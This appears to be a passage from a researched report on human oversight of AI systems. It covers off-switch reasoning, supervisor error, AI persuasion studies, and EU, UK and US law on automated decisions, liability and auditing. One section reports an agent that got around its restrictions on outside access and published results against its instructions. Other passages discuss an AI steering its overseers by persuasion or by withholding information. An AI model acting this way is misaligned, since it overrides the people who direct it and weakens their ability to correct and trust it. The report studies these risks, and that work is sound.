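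Garber and colleagues assume a single round, free questions, and a rational person who shares the AI's payoff. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything the person wants. For example, she may object to software deleting her files without permission, even when it deletes the right ones.

### Why a fallible person should still supervise

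The models that favor bypassing a person assume that the AI is trying to achieve what she wants. If its aims are wrong, its confidence measures how likely an order is to serve those aims, not hers. Suppose an AI estimates that each order has a 95% chance of being good, which is accurate if its aims are right. If there is a 10% chance that its aims are wrong, and only half its orders are good in that case, the real chance is 90.5%. The highest error rate at which a person is still worth asking then rises from 5% to 9.5%. The AI's estimate omits this adjustment, so the hospital has to make it.

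A fault in an AI can also repeat in every hospital that uses it before anyone notices, whereas a physician with a mistaken belief about a drug harms her own patients. The developer can repair every copy of the AI at once, while hospitals have to retrain physicians one at a time. But somebody must first discover the fault and have the power to halt the system. Copied errors are therefore a stronger argument for keeping the power to halt the system than for making a physician approve every order.

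Authority can also be hard to withdraw. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee who ignores criticism and can avoid dismissal by using legal technicalities or manipulating colleagues. Even an AI that never resists might be difficult to remove. After leaving prescriptions to the software for several years, a hospital may have too few physicians who can take over. A hospital that supervises for too long loses some of the AI's benefit, but it can relax the supervision later.

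OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its authority while working on a public benchmark during an internal evaluation. The agent had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's rules told participants to submit them publicly. It got around the restrictions on outside access and published its results.

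OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. After this and other incidents, the company paused internal use of the model. It later restored limited access with a monitor that follows the agent's work throughout and can pause the agent and alert the user.

The published result seems to have done little harm. But the agent had two conflicting instructions, which was a good reason to ask, and answering would have taken someone a minute or two. The company could stop the agent from doing it again, but it couldn't make the other participants forget the method. Its account doesn't establish why the agent followed one instruction over the other, so the case illustrates the value of deference but doesn't confirm any of the models.

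### Supervisors who add harm

A bad supervisor can still be worse than none. In the first example, acting at once is worth 2, while deferring to a person who is right half the time is worth 1. Deferring to one who is wrong 70% of the time is worth −1, which is worse than switching the AI off permanently. Four of Campagner and colleagues' studies found that people with the final say can do worse than the AI alone even when they aren't that bad.

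A person with formal control who approves everything also adds nothing to the AI's decisions, and the hospital may not look for better protection because it has her signature. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If she stops that share of bad actions and approves every good one, the average rises only from 2 to 2.54. A flawless supervisor would raise it to 6.

These objections apply more to a person's power to direct an AI than to her power to stop it. Wrongly stopping an AI usually delays a benefit that may still be available tomorrow, while wrongly ordering it to do something may cause permanent harm. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident. A hospital could let any physician on the ward halt its prescribing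 AI but let only a few people direct it. This works less well where stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a car in fast traffic.

A corrigible AI doesn't have to carry out every order. It can decline, or explain why it thinks the person is wrong, as long as it doesn't resist correction. But if it is persuasive enough, people may seldom try to correct it.

### When advice becomes control

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

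| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many then trained against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

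The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the trained debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose partner's claims were more often false were hardly any more likely to say the partner had lied.

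Keeping personal information from an AI may not reduce its influence much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual detail was a main source of persuasion, and evidence was mixed on whether tailoring messages to the individual made them more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong aims could persuade the people who audit it. Their experiments didn't test this. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, nobody told them whether their partner was an AI, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A physician judging a drug order knows far more about her subject than these volunteers knew about theirs, but knowledge gave only partial protection in the experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

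The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections that are months away, but not for approvals, which take effect at once. The researchers took no measurements in between, so it is unclear whether waiting overnight before a large decision would help.

An AI can change a person's mind without controlling her. If it shows a physician an allergy in the record and she cancels a dangerous order as a result, she has made a better decision of her own. The off-switch game suggests how to distinguish influence from control, since in the game her decision has value only if it depends on whether the action is good.

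In the earlier example, the action has a 60% chance of being good and the person errs 20% of the time, so deferring is worth 4. If the AI always argues for the action and talks her out of half her refusals, justified or not, she allows 90% of the good actions instead of 80%, but 60% of the bad ones instead of 20%, and the value falls to 3. If the AI talks her out of every refusal, the value is 2, the same as if it had never asked. She has the final say throughout, but the AI's advice becomes control to the extent that she follows it whether or not it is right.

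A hospital could measure this in simulated cases by having the AI argue for wrong orders as well as right ones. If its arguments raise physicians' approval of both about equally, that approval is no longer much of a check on the AI. The hospital could then limit the AI to short messages, or to evidence that physicians can look up, though a strict limit would also keep out some information they need.

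An AI can also steer a decision by leaving information out. Garber and colleagues studied a person who doesn't consider what she could learn about the situation from the AI's request for approval. Giving her more information can then make the joint result worse, so even an AI that shares her goals may have reason to show her less. To detect this, the hospital could give some physicians the full record in the same simulated cases and compare their decisions with those of physicians who saw only what the AI selected.

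## Law, liability and institutional responsibility

A hospital can largely decide for itself how much a physician's word counts against an AI's. A public agency has less freedom, because the people it makes decisions about have legal rights. Imagine an agency that pays disability benefits and has a program that scores each claim from 0 to 100. A high score means that the claimant resembles people whose past claims turned out to be invalid. The agency could use the program in four ways:

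- *Deciding.* The program grants or refuses the claim, and an officer approves the result before it takes effect.
- *Recommending.* The officer sees the score and decides.
- *Checking.* The officer decides, and the program then flags decisions that don't fit the score. She may ignore the flag.
- *Blocking.* The officer decides, but the program stops payment on any high-scoring claim she has granted.

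### Which designs the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes judging who is eligible for essential public benefits. Three articles of the Act matter most for the agency. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the rules on which systems are high-risk, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers the duties of *deployers*, the organizations that use a system. *Providers* are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market.

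The agency can't avoid these duties by having an officer make the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human intervention doesn't by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. A system for a listed use is therefore high-risk whether it makes the decision or only recommends one.

Checking seems to have a better chance of an exemption. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

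- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of completed human work
- it detects decision patterns, or departures from earlier ones, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission seems to reject any general exemption for low-risk systems that meet none of the AI Act's four conditions for exemption. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of systems that meet a condition. These include software that improves completed work by polishing the language of a finished document, and software that checks afterwards whether a teacher's grades depart from his usual pattern.

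The benefits program still doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. A score based on a claimant's resemblance to past claimants is therefore profiling. A checker that only tests whether the officer used the right year's income limit would have a much stronger case for exemption, but it would catch fewer kinds of mistake.

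A program that detects departures from earlier patterns by comparing an officer's decisions with her own past decisions may be evaluating her performance at work, which is also profiling. The exemption could then fail to cover the situation it seems to describe. The teacher example suggests that legislators didn't intend this, but the wording allows that reading.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make a system's intended purpose central to its classification. That purpose is determined from the instructions, sales materials and technical documents together, so a disclaimer in the terms of service won't help a company whose advertisements promote a high-risk use. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly and doesn't apply them to one part of a larger system if the parts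 together materially influence a decision about a person. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both duties but shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds in the EU database. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to spot weak reasoning.

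### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

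These powers affect the blocking design most. Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversight must be able to reverse a block, but they need not include the officer whose decision the program stopped. The agency could satisfy the article by making her refer the case to a senior colleague, and the program would still have real power over her.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects people from unsupervised AI but sets no separate standard for AI that supervises people. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but does not limit how often they may wrongly block a person's decision. An agency would have to work out for itself whether an AI supervisor prevents more mistakes than it causes.

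The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. But awareness is a weak remedy. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment misused the AI's predictions even though they had studied its track record. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce.

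*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly finds that regulators lack clear standards for deciding when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A certificate from a training course is easy to inspect but proves little. Testing overseers with planted errors would give better evidence, but the Act doesn't expressly require it.

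Remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera, is the only use with a set minimum number of overseers. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who see the same high-confidence match may repeat each other's mistake, so the second confirmation is most useful if each person checks without knowing the other's answer.

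The Omnibus postponed these oversight duties without changing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agency that introduced the benefits program in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14.

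The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, so the agency couldn't use the weaker duty to excuse an untrained officer.

### When a score counts as the decision

In data protection law, the first question is instead whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of benefits clearly does. The main exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent, and each requires safeguards.

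Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the word "solely" encourages organizations to add a person to the process, call the system "human in the loop" and argue that these protections no longer apply. They call this use of reassuring language *humanwashing*, after the "greenwashing" of polluting products.

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied an unfavorable score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained only the general method and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

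The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. This suggests that decision-makers depended on the score, but they may simply have agreed with it. Suppose officers refuse 90% of high-scoring benefit claims. If they also refuse 85% of them when the agency hides the score, the score changes little. If they refuse only 40% without it, the score accounts for most of the refusals. An agency could hide the score in a random sample of cases to learn whether its officers draw strongly on the program. The Court didn't demand this kind of evidence, though it would be more informative than officers' assurances that they think for themselves.

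A person's signature may not be enough to show that a person made the decision. In April 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had barred from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court regarded the staff's role in several of them as little more than symbolic.

Applied to the benefits program, the two laws give different answers:

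| Use of the program | Solely automated under the GDPR? | Who must be able to reverse the output under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Yes, if approval is a formality | The approving officer |
| Recommending | Probably, if officers draw strongly on the score | The deciding officer |
| Checking | Usually not, unless officers routinely give way to the flag | The officer who receives the flag |
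| Blocking | Probably, if nobody reviews the block | An assigned overseer, perhaps a senior colleague |

In the blocking row, the officer's examination of the claim doesn't protect the claimant, because she granted the claim and the program then blocked the payment.

Britain has since moved away from the EU's rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if the organization informs people, lets them put their case and challenge the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so the Act would loosen the rules less for disability benefit decisions than for car loan decisions.

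The same Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no *meaningful* human involvement, and requires organizations to consider how far profiling produced the result. This definition addresses rubber-stamping more directly than the word "solely" does. But the Act moves much of the protection to after the decision. A claimant who doesn't understand the letter, or is too ill to reply, may never use the right to a human review.

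### American tests for advice and dismissal

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before a state ends their benefits. The ruling would apply to all four designs if they cut off existing payments, because it depends on what the claimant loses, not on who or what made the decision.

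Medical software has a rule that tracks the difference between advice and control more closely. A law of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- it doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns
- it displays or analyzes medical information about a patient or about medicine in general
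- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

PRAIM's mammography software would fail the test because it reads images. A program that notes a patient's diabetes, cites the guideline on steroids and suggests that the physician reconsider the prescription could pass. If it blocked the prescription instead, it would be hard to describe as merely supporting or giving a recommendation. Software that fails the test is subject to the FDA's device rules, but failing doesn't make it illegal.

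In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to say that it no longer intends to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency had previously treated a single specific answer as a reason to regulate. The urgency of a decision still counts against an exemption, because a clinician with seconds to act can't review the software's reasoning.

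A company can meet the FDA's condition by providing a clear page of reasons, even if nobody opens it, but patients depend on clinicians actually reviewing those reasons. Review may also fail to catch errors. The Nigerian health workers studied by Abaluck and colleagues could read the model's comments and compare them with the patient, yet they accepted harmful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones. Regulators could ask for a trial in which some recommendations are wrong, but that would remove much of the benefit of an exemption designed to spare low-risk software such trials.

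A 2026 California law deals with firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same problem as in the GDPR, because a manager who signs a dismissal without looking into it gives the worker almost no protection. The law's protection therefore depends on how thoroughly the employer must have the manager investigate.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

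These rules govern how organizations set up a system. When someone is harmed, courts also have to decide who pays. A claimant who wrongly loses benefits will usually appeal against the agency, and the officer rarely pays personally. A physician faces more personal risk, because a patient can sue her or her hospital for negligence.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) set out the American position in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. A patient generally has to show that the physician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused an injury. Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose. If the physician follows the recommendation and the patient is harmed, the patient can argue that the physician departed from normal practice. If the physician gives the usual dose and the AI was right, she has a good defense, even though the higher dose would have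 been better for the patient.

The law therefore makes it safest for physicians to use AI to confirm what they would do anyway. That protects patients from strange advice, but it wastes the AI's advice when it is most valuable, which is when the AI is right and normal practice is wrong. This could change if consulting AI becomes part of normal practice, since ignoring it might then count as negligence.

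Jurors may not view physicians' use of AI as lawyers expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants thought better of a physician who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than of one who rejected it. But when the AI advised non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not protect the physician in the same way. Participants read short written cases and did not hear from lawyers or deliberate as a jury, so their judgments are a rough guide to verdicts.

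Logs add to the pressure on people to follow an AI system's advice. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and these can show that a physician dismissed a warning shortly before a patient was injured. Correctly ignoring hundreds of false alerts is less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

The effect of legal pressure to follow AI alerts can depend on how accurate the physician is unaided. In the earlier example of an AI adviser with a 5% false-alert rate, the physician followed 60% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. If fear of a lawsuit raised these shares to 80% and 50%, the error rate of a physician who is wrong 15% of the time unaided would fall from 8.65% to about 7.5%. The error rate of one who is wrong only 2% of the time unaided would rise from 2.02% to about 3.2%.

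Patients might instead sue the company that made the AI. The EU considered an AI Liability Directive to help injured people prove their case, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Wilson and colleagues report that the proposal did not cover systems in which a person played a role, which would have given companies another reason to involve one. They also cite citizen groups who complained that proving causation would have remained a huge obstacle.

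A separate EU directive will make software producers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty dosing program but not a claimant whose only loss was three months' benefits.

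### Moral crumple zones

Even where the organization pays, the blame may fall on the person working most closely with the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of an operator who had little control over what happened.

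One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself with a safety driver on board. Its software failed to identify Herzberg correctly in time, and Uber had disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

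Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticized Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. She was at fault, but that doesn't explain why hers was the only criminal conviction.

Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. An officer who must approve 200 claims in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the file will name her as the approver without recording her workload.

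Article 26 could help correct this. It requires the agency to give its overseers training, authority and support, so a lawyer could argue that the agency broke the law by failing to provide these before the officer made any mistake. The duty protects her only if someone measures her working conditions, including the time she had per claim, the information on her screen and what happened to colleagues who often said no.

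Removing all responsibility from overseers may make them less careful. A reasonable rule would hold the officer responsible for mistakes that she had the time, knowledge and power to catch, and the agency or provider responsible for the rest. Courts will find it hard to draw this line after an accident, because a warning sign that was one of hundreds looks obvious in hindsight.

### Green's case against oversight rules

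In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that the policies themselves do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for any damage onto the staff who operate the algorithms.

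Involving a person in a decision may do little to ensure that it is correct, as the case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used its MiDAS software to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings made by the software alone and concluded that about 93% involved no fraud. Thousands more findings were wrong in cases where staff had played some part. A law that required only staff involvement would have permitted this second group of errors.

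Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. Second, it would have to publish this justification and evidence for democratic review and get approval before using the system. If officers couldn't catch the benefits program's mistakes in a trial, the agency couldn't cite their oversight as a safeguard.

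One reply is that Green asks too much of a single overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for faults across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A system may still be safe when an officer misses a wrongful refusal, if an analyst notices that refusals have doubled in one district. Individual failures are therefore weaker evidence that oversight as a whole has failed, but to meet Green's demand for evidence, an agency would still have to show that the analyst does notice such changes.

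Green's proposal might also protect bad human decisions. An agency that has to prove its program safe can meanwhile keep using officers whose error rate nobody has measured. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children whose caseworkers could see a risk score had fewer hospital admissions for injury, so a long delay could have harmed children. The best answer is to test both arrangements in a limited randomized trial, as Grimon and Mills did, which would produce the evidence Green wants without committing the agency to the program.

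Public approval can't replace claimants' individual rights, because most voters don't expect to claim disability benefits and may therefore support a harsh program. Publishing the evidence would still help, because claimants' lawyers and independent researchers could find errors that legislators missed.

The AI Act contains a partial version of Green's first stage. Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that identifies who could be harmed and describes how people will oversee the system (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). But describing oversight is much easier than showing that it works. The Omnibus requires the EU's AI Office to supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, and allows public bodies to refer to their existing data protection assessments. This saves work, but it could lead people to complete the assessment without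 thinking.

### Officers under watch

The checking and blocking designs put both officers and claims under scrutiny. Each flag records an officer's disagreement with the program, and a manager can easily use those records to rank officers. Penda Health used a mild version of this with its red alerts.

Annex III also lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers, so a provider that sells the benefits checker as a way to assess staff has a second reason to treat it as high-risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. This duty doesn't require employers to get their agreement, and workers can't tell from the notice whether the checker's flags are correct.

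Teachers in Houston challenged their school district's use of a private company's algorithm to rate them by their students' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't even check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

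The benefits agency could separate learning from discipline by showing flags to the officer at once but giving managers only totals for the office. Managers could examine an individual's record only after an independent review had confirmed a pattern of mistakes. This would make it harder to find a careless officer quickly. But an officer who expects every disagreement to count against her has a reason to defer, and the agency then loses the judgement it employs her for.

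### A way for claimants to object

Claimants need a way to challenge both the officer and the program. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the agency must tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated.

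An explanation lets a claimant correct a wrong fact, such as an income figure that belongs to someone else with the same name, but it may not let him dispute the choice of what to measure. Ji observes that an AI system can turn need into a predicted cost, or opportunity into an eligibility threshold, before any individual decision begins. If a program treats missed appointments as a sign of an invalid claim, a man whose illness makes him miss appointments will find no wrong fact in his file to correct. He needs a way to challenge the rule, perhaps together with others it affects.

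The person who hears the appeal should first decide without seeing the score or the original decision, to avoid anchoring on them. The agency also has to restore more than the missing payments where it can, because three months' back payment doesn't return a flat to someone who has already been evicted. Ji argues for restoring the options that people lose when an AI-guided decision goes wrong.

However, appeals are a poor measure of the program's accuracy, because people who are paid by mistake seldom complain and many who are wrongly refused give up. Someone therefore has to look for unreported errors.

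### Who checks the checker

For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later. The Omnibus requires them to share the documents that fundamental rights bodies, such as equality authorities, need for their work. These bodies can read the provider's figures, but they may have to test the system in use to learn how officers respond to it.

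An auditor who looks only at the program's alerts could easily get the wrong answer. Suppose officers decide 10,000 claims, wrongly granting 200 and wrongly refusing 300. The blocking program examines only the claims they grant and stops 160 of the 200 wrongful payments. The provider can truthfully report that the program catches 80% of wrongful payments. But the program has caught only 32% of all the officers' mistakes, and none of the 300 wrongful refusals that left eligible people without money.

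Officers may then worsen this imbalance by refusing more borderline claims to avoid a block, much as tennis umpires began calling more balls in. The program's record would improve because fewer wrong payments would reach it.

To detect this, the auditor should draw a random sample from all claims, including refusals and decisions that the program never flagged. Experienced officers from outside the office could decide these claims again without seeing the score or the first result. Their decisions wouldn't be perfect, but they would give the auditor a standard independent of the program and the officers it checks. The auditor also needs the refusal rate from before the office began using the program.
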